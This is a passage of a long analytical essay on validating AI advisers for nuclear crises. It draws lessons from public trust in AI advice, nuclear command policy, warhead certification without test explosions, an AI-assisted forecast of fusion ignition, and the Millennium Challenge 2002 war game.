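People changed their answer in about 23% of the rounds with advice. They did so most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in testing, they followed the AI more than the human. Those who knew least about AI were somewhat wary of it, those with a little experience relied on it most, and reliance leveled off among the most experienced. Experience was not randomly assigned, so this does not prove that a short course would make officers overconfident, but it is a reason to test whether it would.

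Telling people that the AI had undergone extensive testing raised the rate at which they switched their answers by less than two percentage points, about half the effect of making the aircraft harder to identify. If real operators behave the same way, careful validation may do little to make them trust good aids more than bad ones. Some of the advice was correct, so switching was not always a mistake, and the switching rate measures reliance on the adviser rather than bias alone.

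Surveys like these can show that an effect exists and compare training methods or screen designs, but they can't measure how often trained officers would defer to a machine in a real crisis. Officers might be more careful because the stakes are real, or less careful because the system had always been right for years. With thousands of indicators instead of 25, they might also have no practical way to check its advice. A difference between two training methods is more likely to hold for real crews than the figure of 31.4%, though the difference also needs testing with them.

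### AI in US nuclear command

Official policy keeps the launch decision with people. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch. The agreement is not binding, as the retired US general Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. The US defense authorization act for 2025 states that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In March 2025 the head of US Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton, told senators that AI would remain subordinate to human authority.

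These commitments leave open how much AI may shape what a president sees before deciding. Shanahan is especially worried about AI in ordinary intelligence and conventional weapons systems, because it could influence nuclear decisions without leaders knowing. Two reports might then seem to confirm each other independently, even though the same model had produced the error in both.

It is unclear how far nuclear states have integrated AI into their nuclear command systems. Shanahan saw no evidence in September 2025 that any of them intended to put AI directly into these systems. But Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, thought it highly likely that integration had already begun. They cited Strategic Command's statement that AI was "central" to modernization, and partnerships between AI companies and the nuclear weapons laboratories. The partnerships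 are weak evidence about warning systems, since the laboratories do research rather than run the warning network.

The case for AI is strongest where it helps to interpret sensor data. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. AI could also spot a malfunctioning sensor, or combine satellite, radar and intelligence data faster than analysts can, which would give leaders more time. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans in 2026 for technology to combine data in this way.

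Developers can use real launches and past false detections to test a filter that removes false tracks, but they have no recorded attacks on which to test an AI that judges whether a launch is the start of a war. Agahi argues that this judgment also depends on political and military context that the AI may lack. In the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers found the error mainly by noticing that one source disagreed with another. Combining the data into a single score could hide such a disagreement, so a safer design would keep each sensor's reading on the screen.

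A memo from the Federation of American Scientists, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, proposes a standard way to assess AI systems for nuclear command before the military adopts them. Strategic Command, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile and two Pentagon policy offices would write the framework. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office would apply it. Testers would measure how often a model presents false content as fact, using data like those it would process in service. They would also study operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and red teams would attack both the software and its users. These tests would provide far better evidence than a public survey because they would involve the actual equipment and crews, but someone would still have to invent the missile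 attack used in them.

Governments can also rely less on warnings. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear states are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways when they are confident in their second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive an attack and let them retaliate. A government that trusts its submarines to survive does not have to act on a warning, because it can wait to see whether any warheads land. Shanahan warns that AI could help an adversary find those submarines, which would put leaders back under pressure to act on a warning they could not check in time.

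## Certifying nuclear weapons without test explosions

A government that plans to retaliate only after enemy warheads land depends on its own warheads working. The United States conducted its last nuclear test explosion in 1992, but the directors of its weapons laboratories must still tell the president every year whether the aging warheads would perform as designed. This is easier than judging whether leaders will start a war, because physical laws determine how a warhead behaves and the laboratories have records of more than a thousand test explosions. But none of those tests used a warhead in its present condition, and specialists disagree about how much that matters.

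### What the laboratories use instead of explosions

The United States conducted 1,054 nuclear test explosions between 1945 and 1992, according to the official count in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Congress passed a temporary moratorium in 1992, and presidents have continued it voluntarily. In 1993 President Bill Clinton set up stockpile stewardship, a program to maintain confidence in the weapons without test explosions.

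The nuclear part of a modern warhead has two stages. The primary explodes first and has to release enough energy to set off the secondary. Engineers can test the electrical parts around these stages many times and report their reliability as an ordinary statistic. They have never been able to do this for the nuclear stages because there were too few test explosions even before 1992, according to Raboin's (2013) *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship*, a guide for new practitioners at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The reliability figures sent to the Defense Department therefore count the nuclear part as 1.0, or perfectly reliable.

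Much of the evidence from the old tests was also indirect. George Miller, a former director of Livermore who was responsible for more than a dozen tests, writes in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (2025) that very few of the devices were tested in anything like the way the military would have used them. Designers could not observe the inside of an exploding device, so they inferred its yield from outside measurements and used simulations to work out why it had behaved as it did. In Miller's view, certification was always a judgment by experts, and the explosions were often not the most important evidence for it.

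Engineers take apart a sample of weapons every year. If they find that the chemical explosive has changed with age, they can measure the aged material, compare it with fresh material and fire some of it in an experiment without a nuclear yield. They put the measurements into a simulation of the whole warhead, after checking that the simulation reproduces the recorded results of past test explosions. The simulation predicts how much performance the warhead has lost, and the engineers compare this with how much it can lose and still work. For some questions they also run subcritical experiments, which never reach a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States had carried out 34 of these by May 2024.

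A rival laboratory then reviews the work. Livermore and Los Alamos design the nuclear stages, and a third laboratory, Sandia, is responsible for most of the other parts. According to Miller, the team responsible for a warhead presents its evaluation to its laboratory's director, who also hears from a team at the other design laboratory and from an internal red team. The reviewers do their own calculations rather than relying on the first team's. The three directors and the commander of US Strategic Command, who has a separate panel of experts, each send the president an assessment, including whether a test explosion is necessary. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that the directors have completed this certification every year since 1996, most recently on September 22, 2025.

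### Gates, margins and uncertainties

Around 2000 the design laboratories began to express these judgments in a common form, called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (Goodwin and Juzaitis, 2006), written by two of their senior managers, sets out the method. Experts divide the explosion into successive steps and list what could go wrong at each. For each step they define a performance gate, the range within which some physical quantity must lie for the weapon to work.

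JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed QMU in 2004. Its report, *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005), explains gates by comparing them to a gasoline engine. The engine produces no power if the spark is too weak to ignite the fuel, but once the spark is strong enough, making it stronger barely changes the power. A graph of power against spark energy therefore has a cliff, and a sensible designer keeps the spark energy well above the edge. The energy from a warhead's primary is like the spark energy, because the secondary fails if it gets too little.

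The margin, M, is the distance between the predicted value and the threshold. The uncertainty, U, is how far wrong the two figures might be. As an invented example, suppose that the secondary needs a primary yield of 6 units, give or take 0.5, and that the simulation predicts 9, give or take 1. The margin is

M = 9 − 6 = 3

If both errors could be at their worst together, analysts add them:

U = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so M/U = 2.0

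If the errors are independent, they are unlikely to be at their worst together, and analysts take the square root of the sum of their squares:

U = √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12, so M/U ≈ 2.7

When the errors are added together, a ratio above 1 means that even the lowest credible yield (8 here) is above the highest credible threshold (6.5 here). Goodwin and Juzaitis wanted the ratio to be well above 1 at every gate. Raboin, who treats the errors as independent when combining them, describes values above 3 as high confidence and values below 2 as lower confidence.

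To turn the ratio into a probability, one has to know how the errors are distributed. If the figures of 1 and 0.5 are standard deviations of normal distributions, the chance that the primary falls short is about 0.4%. If they are the half-widths of Lorentzian distributions, which are also bell-shaped but have much fatter tails, the chance is about 15%. The laboratories have too few test explosions to establish the distribution for the nuclear parts, so they estimate it from simulations and expert judgment.

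The ratio also depends on definitions. JASON's default formula subtracts U from the margin before dividing, which would turn the ratio of 2.0 into 1.0 for the same warhead. Someone comparing two warheads therefore needs to know how each team calculated its ratio.

A more serious problem is an effect that nobody has included. Suppose that some unmodeled form of aging reduces the primary's yield by 2 units. The true margin is then 1, and with the errors added together the true ratio is 1/1.5, or 0.67, so the warhead might fail. Analysts who don't know about the effect would still report a ratio of 2.0. They could add an allowance for unknown effects, which Raboin lists among the sources of uncertainty. An allowance of 0.2 units would lower the reported ratio to about 1.8, and one of 2 units would lower it to about 0.9. But analysts can't tell which allowance is more appropriate, because they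 don't know how large the unknown effects are.

### What two reviews approved and criticized

JASON called QMU highly promising but unfinished. For most of the failure modes its members heard about, the ratio of margin to uncertainty was between 2 and 10. It was too low for at least one component, so the designers modified the design to raise it, which slightly lowered the ratio for another part. This is good evidence that the method helps engineers decide what to work on, though it doesn't show that the other ratios were right.

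Eardley and colleagues criticized the ratios as incomplete. They said the laboratories needed a formal process for finding every cliff and should follow uncertainties through the whole explosion rather than treat each gate on its own. They also warned against studying margins separately from uncertainties, because a change that increases a margin may make the weapon less like those that designers had tested. Staff disagreed about what QMU was. Some thought it was basically statistics, while others thought there were too few test explosions for statistics to be relevant.

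JASON also suggested counting the past tests that surprised weapons experts, to estimate how often they are wrong for reasons they haven't thought of. After informal conversations with laboratory staff, its members guessed that about 24 of nearly 1,200 tests, or 2%, had been surprises. They had not gone through the records, and they proposed that an outside historian do so and publish the result. Forecasters of nuclear war have no comparable record of their own surprises. The 2% figure is hard to apply to the present stockpile. It may be too high, because many tests were of new ideas, and designers have analyzed the weapons now in service more carefully. It may also be too low, because experts then saw a new explosion about every two weeks on average and could learn from their mistakes, whereas their successors have seen none.

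Congress then asked the National Research Council for its own evaluation. The council's committee found QMU "sound and valuable" and wanted the laboratories to use it more. But in the chapter *Use of the QMU Methodology* (National Research Council, 2009), it found that the laboratories had not identified all the gates or worked out the margin and uncertainty for each. They also had not agreed whether an uncertainty meant one standard deviation or two, a choice that can halve the ratio of margin to uncertainty.

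The committee's most serious criticisms were of the simulations. They left out some physical effects that scientists knew might be important, and computers were too slow to run the best physics models accurately. Where designers did not understand the physics in detail, they used four adjustable numbers, known as knobs, and set them to match past explosions. The committee called these knobs the largest gap in scientific understanding of the nuclear explosion. A simulation tuned this way can match past explosions for the wrong reasons, as Oreskes and colleagues warned about groundwater models. The laboratories' estimates of uncertainty were also somewhat circular, because they came partly from varying the inputs to the same simulations. Miller reports that the laboratories have since replaced some adjustable numbers with physics based on data.

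Expert judgment therefore remained essential, and the committee expected it to remain so for the foreseeable future. Designers told the committee that such judgment comes from experience, so the number of experts would shrink unless the laboratories gave new staff real projects and experiments to learn from.

The committee also showed that "90% confidence" can mean two different things, which a single M/U ratio does not distinguish. In its first example, manufacturing varies, and 90% of the warheads will work. In its second, the warheads are practically identical, and there is a 90% chance that all of them work and a 10% chance that none does. Using two warheads raises the chance of at least one success to 99% in the first example but leaves it at 90% in the second.

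New designs were harder to certify. A separate chapter, *QMU and the RRW Program* (National Research Council, 2009), considers a planned replacement warhead that the laboratories hoped to certify without an explosion. The committee noted that the designers of the Hiroshima bomb had predicted its yield to within a factor of two without testing the design, but a modern warhead would need a more accurate prediction. The committee thought the laboratories could in principle certify a new design if it was close to tested ones, preferably between two of them, and if its ratios were above about 3. But the laboratories had no agreed way to measure closeness. A new feature could also create a new way to fail. For example, adding plutonium to a primary may increase the yield margin but reduce the margin of safety in an accident. The committee therefore wanted outside experts, such as retired designers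 and perhaps British ones, to check the work with their own simulations.

### Whether the evidence is wearing out

The best-argued case against relying on stewardship is *The Scientific Foundation for Assessing the Nuclear Performance of Weapons* (Hopkins and Sharp, 2019). Nearly all the devices in the archived tests were new, while those in the stockpile are old, and engineers have refurbished or modified some of them. Hopkins and Sharp argue that small changes may have large effects, because the physics is strongly nonlinear and because designers had to get a high yield from a small, light device. Laboratories accept a simulation only if it agrees with the old explosions, but this agreement does not test its predictions about an aged warhead. They argue that the only unequivocal proof would be a record of correct predictions, and that nobody can build such a record without explosions.

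Hopkins and Sharp also think that the standard of proof has dropped from direct evidence that a weapon works to an absence of evidence that it doesn't. Under the moratorium, designers rely more on expert judgment but can no longer correct it with test explosions. The laboratories can ask for a test if they find a serious problem, but some serious problems in the past were found only because of a test.

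Miller's paper replies to Mark Schneider, who used this argument in 2025 to call for the United States to resume testing. Schneider compared stewardship to putting an aircraft into service without a flight test. Miller answers that the old tests never gave the kind of proof Schneider has in mind, and that today's questions are narrower. Designers used to ask whether an untried concept would work at all, but now they mostly ask whether aging or a replaced part has damaged a design that did work. They can often measure such changes directly, and they have increased margins where needed.

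Miller also points to better simulations, which now run on computers ten million times as powerful as those of 30 years ago. From the 1960s, simulations seemed to show test explosions violating the conservation of energy, a discrepancy that physicists eventually resolved through better theory, simulations and experiments. Designers once had to retune the simulations for each test. Simulations can now match whole categories of past tests, often with little retuning, but Miller acknowledges that no single approach yet reproduces the entire archive.

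Schneider claimed that testing could be done for what it costs to run the National Ignition Facility, Livermore's fusion laser, about $400 million a year. But Miller notes that the testing budget in 1985 was equivalent to about $1.65 billion today.

Miller is right that a handful of explosions could not measure reliability. Five successes in five tests would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 45%. But this calculation assumes that each warhead fails or works independently of the others. The best argument for a test is that if aging has ruined every warhead of one type, as in the committee's second example of 90% confidence, a single explosion would very probably reveal it. Miller answers that the remaining risk is already minimal, and that a few demonstration tests would probably succeed and might make designers overconfident. That is plausible, but the estimate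 of minimal risk comes from the same methods that Hopkins and Sharp question. Miller also writes that the laboratories regularly predict how weapons will perform in their current state, but this doesn't answer the objection that no explosion has checked those predictions.

Outsiders can't settle the matter because most of the program's successes are classified. Miller spent a career in the program and might be expected to defend it, but told Congress in 1992 that further limits on testing would be imprudent, so the paper reflects a change of mind. It names overconfidence as the main risk at the laboratories and calls for a thorough outside review with access to the secret data. The last such review was in 1999. Another would cost far less than a test explosion and could examine every type of warhead.

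The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Miller says that stewardship is valid only as long as changes stay well within what the old tests covered and margins are sufficient. The two sides therefore disagree about how far a warhead can differ from the tested designs before the old tests stop being good evidence about it. The 2009 committee found no agreed way to measure that difference, which matters more now that the laboratories are beginning to consider designs that differ in some details from any they have tested.

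### Decisions on testing in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would test its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Energy Secretary Chris Wright soon said that this did not mean nuclear explosions (McKenzie, 2025, *Trump Order to 'Start' Nuclear Testing Raises Questions for DOE*). Other officials left the possibility open. In February 2026 a State Department official said that the country was ready to match secret low-yield tests that it accused China and Russia of conducting (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). Both countries deny the accusation. In March another State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, told senators that the administration had not decided what a testing program would look like (Republic World, 2026, *'Made No Decision...'*).

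The United States set off an underground explosion in Nevada on September 30, 2026. NNSA (2026), the agency that runs the weapons laboratories, described it as a chemical explosion meant to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests. On October 9, in *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Daryl Kimball still described resumed US testing as a threat rather than a decision. Kimball also called the seismic data on the alleged Chinese test of June 2020 inconclusive. The official goal is to be ready for a full explosive test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential order.

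The administration says it wants to test to match its rivals, not because it doubts American warheads. In March the commander of US nuclear forces supported the latest certification, according to Air Force Times' *Commander heading US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests*. Low-yield tests would also do little to answer Hopkins and Sharp. Miller notes that tests produce less useful data as their explosive power falls, and considers the smallest ones less worthwhile than subcritical experiments. Testing for political reasons might therefore end the moratorium while giving designers little information about whether the aged warheads work.

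### Whether the same methods could certify an AI adviser

The builders of an AI system that advises leaders in a nuclear crisis can't fully test it either, and for a narrow task they can use the same arithmetic. Suppose that a command center needs software to translate at least 95% of intercepted messages correctly, and that on a large sample of old messages it gets 98% right, give or take one percentage point. M is 3, U is 1 and the ratio is 3. If the system instead advises on whether to put bombers on alert, the ratio can't be calculated, because nobody has a scale for how close such advice comes to starting a war or knows where on that scale the cliff would be. Stewardship works as well as it does because warheads meet several conditions, and an AI adviser meets some of these much better than others.

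Warhead designers can compare their simulations with more than a thousand past full-scale test explosions, including failures that showed where some of the cliffs are. There is no such archive for AI advice in nuclear crises. Historical crises are a poor replacement, because there are few of them and no AI advised the leaders. Their outcomes are also usually in a language model's training data, so the model may be recalling an outcome rather than predicting it. Hopkins and Sharp fear that the laboratories are losing the evidence from full-scale tests, and the builders of an AI adviser would start without any equivalent.

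**Known physics.** The laws that govern a warhead are mostly known, though simulations still approximate some of them. When the codes seemed to violate the conservation of energy, physicists could be sure they had misunderstood something, because no explosion breaks that law. No equally firm law describes how frightened leaders behave, so an analyst could not catch a bad model of a crisis this way. The 2009 committee's advice to move new designs away from cliffs also assumes that designers know which direction is safer. That direction is less clear in a crisis, where putting bombers on alert might deter an attack or provoke one.

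Officials can still leave room for error without knowing the point at which failure begins. For example, they could refuse to let the system's advice trigger any step that they cannot reverse within a few hours. This is a margin in the ordinary sense, although nobody can calculate its ratio to the uncertainty.

An AI system is easier to keep unchanged than a warhead, because a stored copy of software does not corrode. A government could keep one version for decades and go on using its old test results. If it switches to a newer model, it must decide, as the designers of a new warhead must, whether the new version is similar enough to the old one for those results to apply. Even if the software stays the same, though, leaders, weapons and alliances change, and an adversary who learns about the system may try to mislead it. Evidence about how well the system works in a crisis would therefore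 go out of date.

Engineers can test a detonator or a piece of aged explosive on its own because they know roughly what the next stage needs from it. Developers can likewise test some parts of an AI adviser separately, such as translation, arithmetic and document retrieval, by checking them against known answers. But the final recommendation depends on how the system weighs everything at once, and its effect depends on how a tired official reads it. Even for warheads, JASON questioned whether a stage could be treated as simply passed or failed, since how narrowly the weapon passes one stage may affect the next. If an adviser translates every message correctly but misjudges what an opponent wants, tests of its parts will not reveal the mistake.

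Review by independent rivals is the easiest condition to imitate. A government could ask a competing developer to attack the system, as Livermore and Los Alamos review each other's warheads, and could require named officials to sign an annual statement of what they do and do not know about it. The two laboratories are not fully independent, since they rely on the same archive of explosions, but they have separate staff and their own simulations. AI developers also have separate staff, but their models learn from much of the same text and may share the same mistakes. Asking five copies of one model adds little protection against a flaw they share, as with the practically identical warheads in the committee's second example.

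Evaluators can measure some of this overlap on questions with known answers. If two models are each wrong on 10% of the questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1% of them. If both are wrong on 8%, the second model is right on only a fifth of the questions the first gets wrong. The overlap might be larger or smaller for advice in a real crisis, but a developer whose models often fail on the same ordinary questions would have little basis for presenting their agreement as confirmation.

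## An AI forecast of the first fusion ignition

On December 5, 2022, a laser experiment in California released more fusion energy than the laser had delivered to its target, which no laboratory had done before. A few days earlier, scientists there had used an AI-assisted model to estimate the chance that this would happen. This is a rare case in which people put a probability on an unprecedented event and soon learned whether it occurred. The same laboratory had also predicted success ten years earlier, using simulations without AI, and had been badly wrong.

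### How the simulations failed

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) is the fusion laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL). Its 192 beams heat a metal cylinder about the size of a pencil eraser. The cylinder gives off X-rays, which blast away the outer layer of a tiny capsule and crush the hydrogen fuel inside. If the fuel gets hot and dense enough, it fuses and releases helium nuclei (alpha particles), which heat the surrounding fuel and cause more fusion. Ignition usually means producing more fusion energy than the laser delivers to the target.

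The National Ignition Campaign was supposed to achieve ignition by the end of September 2012. According to LLNL's *National Ignition Campaign Program Completion Report* (2012), the campaign met all but two of its 86 main milestones, missing limited alpha heating and ignition. The best shots released about 2.5 kilojoules. The campaign's progress scale set success at one megajoule, 400 times as much.

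The simulation codes had not predicted such a large shortfall. The Department of Energy's *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (2012) noted that state-of-the-art codes predicted that the designs would ignite or at least show substantial alpha heating. The laser, targets and measuring instruments all worked very well. The reviewers were mainly concerned that the codes matched reality too poorly to help much in choosing the next experiments.

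The codes had not predicted several effects. Material from the capsule's shell mixed into the fuel and cooled it at lower implosion speeds than the designers expected, and yields dropped sharply above about 300 kilometers per second, short of the goal of 370. The compressed fuel was also lopsided. The X-rays pushed on the capsule less effectively than predicted, and modelers had to correct the X-ray input by up to 60% to match the observations.

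Clark, Hinkel and colleagues (2012), in *Detailed implosion modeling of deuterium-tritium layered experiments on the National Ignition Facility*, tried to reproduce individual shots as closely as possible. They adjusted the X-ray input until the simulated capsule imploded at the right time and speed. Most other measurements then matched, but the simulated yields were still five to ten times too high. They acknowledged that different adjustments could fit the data. A modeler who checked only the timing would have thought the simulation was excellent, which is the danger Oreskes and colleagues saw in groundwater models.

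One of the worst errors came from a part that the modelers had included. A very thin plastic membrane, called the tent, held the capsule in place. Clark and colleagues represented it as a little extra thickness on the capsule and found that it barely affected the final shape. In a 2016 paper, they reported that the tent alone reduced the simulated yield of one 2012 shot 15-fold. With all the known flaws included in three dimensions, the simulated yield fell about 50-fold, to within about 40% of the measured value. Including every component of a system is therefore not enough if the model gets the effect of one wrong.

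The codes had earned some trust on easier problems, in tests on lasers with nearly 100 times less energy than NIF. LLNL's completion report says that the team expected to correct the codes as results came in. The team still planned to reach ignition in time. In December 2012 NNSA told Congress that the mismatch reflected "an inadequate understanding of key physics issues", according to *Report defines new path for NIF* (2012). The agency did not think that this cast doubt on current knowledge of the weapons, which is reasonable because the laboratories could check their weapons codes against full-scale explosions, whereas no laser had ever ignited a capsule.

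Expert judgment did better than the codes at first. In mid-2012 the outside reviewers considered ignition that year "highly unlikely", and they were right. Several were optimistic about the next few years, but ignition took ten years. Later estimates were too pessimistic. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022) put current estimates of the energy needed at about 5 to 10 megajoules, up from an early prediction of 1. Five months later, an experiment achieved ignition with 2.05 megajoules.

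### How the forecasting model works

Simulations can often match a shot afterwards, once modelers have tuned uncertain inputs such as the amount of mixing. Before a shot, nobody knows what those inputs will be, as Humbird (2024), in *Predicting performance variability of National Ignition Facility experiments*, points out. The model that Brian Spears and colleagues published in *Science* in August 2025 deals with this by learning from earlier shots how much the inputs vary. Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*, describe the steps behind the 2022 forecast:

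1. The team ran about 30,000 simulations of a shot from August 2021, varying eight inputs. These included the timing of the shock waves, the lopsidedness of the X-rays and the amount of mixing.
2. They trained a neural network to imitate the simulations. Given the eight inputs, it quickly estimates what the simulation would produce, including the fusion yield, the temperature and the shape of the hot fuel. The next step needs about a million such estimates, far too many to run as full simulations.
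3. They worked backwards from the measurements of real shots to the inputs that could have produced them, using Bayes' theorem.
4. They ran a few dozen simulations of the new design and used them to adjust the network, because they might have only two weeks to make a forecast.
5. They put the range of inputs from the earlier shots through the adjusted network to obtain a range of yields for the new design.

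If x stands for the eight inputs and y for the measurements, the third step uses

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) × p(x)

Here p(x) expresses what experts thought about the inputs beforehand, and p(y | x) is high for inputs that would have produced something close to the actual measurements. The team applied this method to the August 2021 shot and three repeats of it. In Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*, Humbird, a team member, described the result as "a distribution of things that go wrong". The probability of ignition is the share of predicted yields that exceed the laser energy. If 500 of 1,000 predicted yields exceed it, the forecast is 50%.

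The neural network speeds up the calculation but adds no physics beyond what is in the simulations. The correction from real shots can compensate for a missing effect only by changing one of the eight inputs. If the simulations had left out the tent, for example, the fit might have attributed the damage it caused to extra mixing. That correction could work well for another capsule of the same kind but badly for a new kind. The December design used more laser energy and a thicker capsule than the August 2021 design. Kruse, Kur and colleagues say in *Predicting N221204 observables from an ensemble of N210808 simulations* that the team slightly modified its model of the variations to allow for these changes.

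### Which number was the prediction

Spears and colleagues give a 74% probability of ignition for the December 2022 shot, compared with about 0.5% for the preceding design. The laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and the capsule released 3.15. But when members of the team described the forecast in talks, they put it at about 50%. The figure for the earlier design has changed too:

| Account | December 2022 design | Earlier design |
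|---|---|---|
| LLNL, on the forecast before the shot | 50.2% | 17.3% |
| Kustowski and colleagues, November 2023 | 48% | 7% |
| Spears and colleagues, August 2025 | 74% | about 0.5% |

Humbird's interview accounts for most of the discrepancy for the December shot. After that shot, the team changed the physics in the model, which raised the probability from about 50% to more than 70%. The prediction was therefore about 50%, and the 74% is a backtest by people who knew the result. Gizmodo nevertheless presents 74% as an accurate advance prediction and the increase as a gain in accuracy. A higher probability for one event that happened is not necessarily more accurate, since a model that always gave 100% would look even better by that measure.

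The changes may well have improved the model. But people who know the result can easily keep the revisions that move the probability toward it and look harder for faults in the others, even if they are trying to be fair. Only shots fired after the team had finalized the new version could show whether it was better.

According to LLNL's account, the team completed its analysis in late November and showed it to senior leaders a few days before the shot. FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment* reported that the laboratory's director, Kim Budil, mentioned a "better than 50% chance" at the press conference the following week. These accounts all come from the laboratory and date from after the shot. Outsiders would have stronger evidence if the laboratory had published the forecast beforehand. There is little reason to suspect that anyone made up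 the number, though, because it is a modest claim.

### How little one success proves

Suppose that one model gives a 74% chance of ignition and another gives 50%. To see how far a success favors the first, divide the probabilities that they gave to it:

0.74 / 0.50 = 1.48

Someone who had considered the two models equally credible would now give the first about a 60% chance of being the better one. That is a weak reason to replace one model with the other.

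The success is better evidence that the new design was an improvement. On the figures from before the shot, ignition was about 2.9 times as likely if the forecast was right as if the new design was no better than the old one (50.2/17.3). On the published figures, it was 148 times as likely (0.74/0.005). Both calculations use the same experiment, so most of the second ratio's apparent strength comes from revisions to the model.

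Repeating the same design provides much more information. Each ignition multiplies the odds in favor of the 74% model by 1.48, and each failure multiplies them by 0.26/0.50, or 0.52. If seven of ten shots ignite, the results favor the 74% model by only about 2.2 to one. If 15 of 20 ignite, they favor it by nearly 14 to one. Humbird told Gizmodo that NIF can make only a couple of dozen ignition attempts a year, so 20 repeats would use most of a year's attempts.

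Repeats also show how much the results vary when the design stays the same. The model predicts a range of yields as well as whether a shot will ignite, and about half the shots should fall in the range to which it gives a 50% probability. The December shot did, near the upper end, but it would take a series of shots to show whether that range is too wide or too narrow. If every shot uses a different design, the team would have trouble telling whether a bad result was due to bad luck or to a mistake in carrying the model over to the new design.

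Soon after the first ignition, Humbird cautioned that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model". Kustowski and colleagues applied the method to later shots, which they said "begin to form a validation set". Their slides make the stronger claim that later shots with the 2.05-megajoule design validated the predictions. By May 2024 LLNL had announced four more ignitions, with up to about 2.4 times as much energy out as in, according to *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025). These show that the first ignition was repeatable, but testing a stated probability also requires the number of failed attempts.

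### What a war or a pandemic lacks

The team could measure its near misses on the same scale as success. The August 2021 shot released 1.35 megajoules from a laser pulse of 1.9 megajoules, about 70% of the energy it needed to release. There is no such scale for how close the Able Archer exercise came to nuclear war. Near misses are easier to measure for pandemics because epidemiologists can count infections and deaths in smaller outbreaks, although a new virus may spread very differently from earlier ones.

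Physicists also knew most of the relevant laws, so they could use eight numbers to describe much of what might go wrong. Even then, the earlier codes were wrong by a factor of five to ten. Epidemiologists understand the basic mechanism of contagion, but they also have to predict how people and governments will respond to it. Analysts forecasting the start of a war could not even be confident that any eight inputs covered the main possibilities.

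A failed shot uses up money and a capsule, but the laboratory can try again under nearly the same conditions. In *Data-driven Prediction of Scaling and Ignition of Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiments*, Gaffney, Humbird and colleagues still describe the data as sparse and incomplete, with unknown random variations between shots. Governments cannot rerun a crisis or a pandemic at all, so they cannot use repetition to tell a bad forecast from bad luck.

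The forecast did not affect the outcome it predicted, either. FedScoop reported that the designers used traditional methods for the December shot and machine learning only for predictions. A capsule also cannot react to a forecast, as a rival government can.

An AI system trained on small wars and then asked about a nuclear one would be in much the same position as the fusion codes in 2010, which their developers had tested only at far lower energies. LLNL discovered the codes' error within about two years because it could fire the laser at full energy and count the neutrons.

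## The Millennium Challenge war game and the limits of red teaming

Military planners cannot start a war to check a plan the way LLNL could fire its laser to check a forecast. They can instead ask a red team to play the enemy and try to defeat the plan. The US military did this in Millennium Challenge 2002, its largest multi-service experiment to that point, held that July and August. In the first days, the red force crippled much of the American fleet in a simulated attack. The organizers then restored most of the ships and took over command of the red force, and the American side won.

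### What the exercise was for

U.S. Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the armed services to fight together, ran the exercise at the request of Congress. More than 13,500 people took part, some in live maneuvers and others in computer simulations. The exercise cost $250 million, according to an Army Times story quoted in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008). In the scenario, set in 2007, an American-led force (Blue) confronted a rogue regional commander (Red) who held disputed islands in a gulf.

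The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning quickly by attacking what an enemy most depends on. The main decision aid being tested was Operational Net Assessment, a database about the enemy that planners were supposed to use to choose targets and foresee the indirect effects of striking them.

Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red. His report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), is dated three days before the exercise ended, and the Defense Department declassified parts of it only in 2024. Van Riper had a stake in the dispute, but he rated several of his own complaints as minor and recorded a software fault that had helped his side. He also quotes the command's analysis plan, which defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept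 but did not include rejecting it.

### The attack and the restart

Van Riper knew that Blue could intercept electronic messages, so he sent sensitive orders by courier and had airfield towers signal with lights. On July 26 about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use flew a rehearsal over land, and he saw no reaction from Blue. Blue had given Red a list of demands with a deadline of the next morning. When more amphibious ships entered the gulf on July 27, Van Riper concluded that war was coming and attacked first with ships, aircraft and missiles.

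Blue's database had contained a warning, in a summary dated July 15, that Red seemed to be training to hit a valuable US ship with missiles from several directions at nearly the same time. Van Riper could not see whether Blue's staff had read the summary, so the failure may have been in the database's analysis or in how people used it.

A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience judged that Blue's losses included several major warships and four amphibious ships. The controllers ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. According to Van Riper, they worked backwards from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue. The naval officer later learned that a fault in the simulation had stopped Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When he removed every hit by those missiles, his count of losses fell by only one ship, a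 cruiser.

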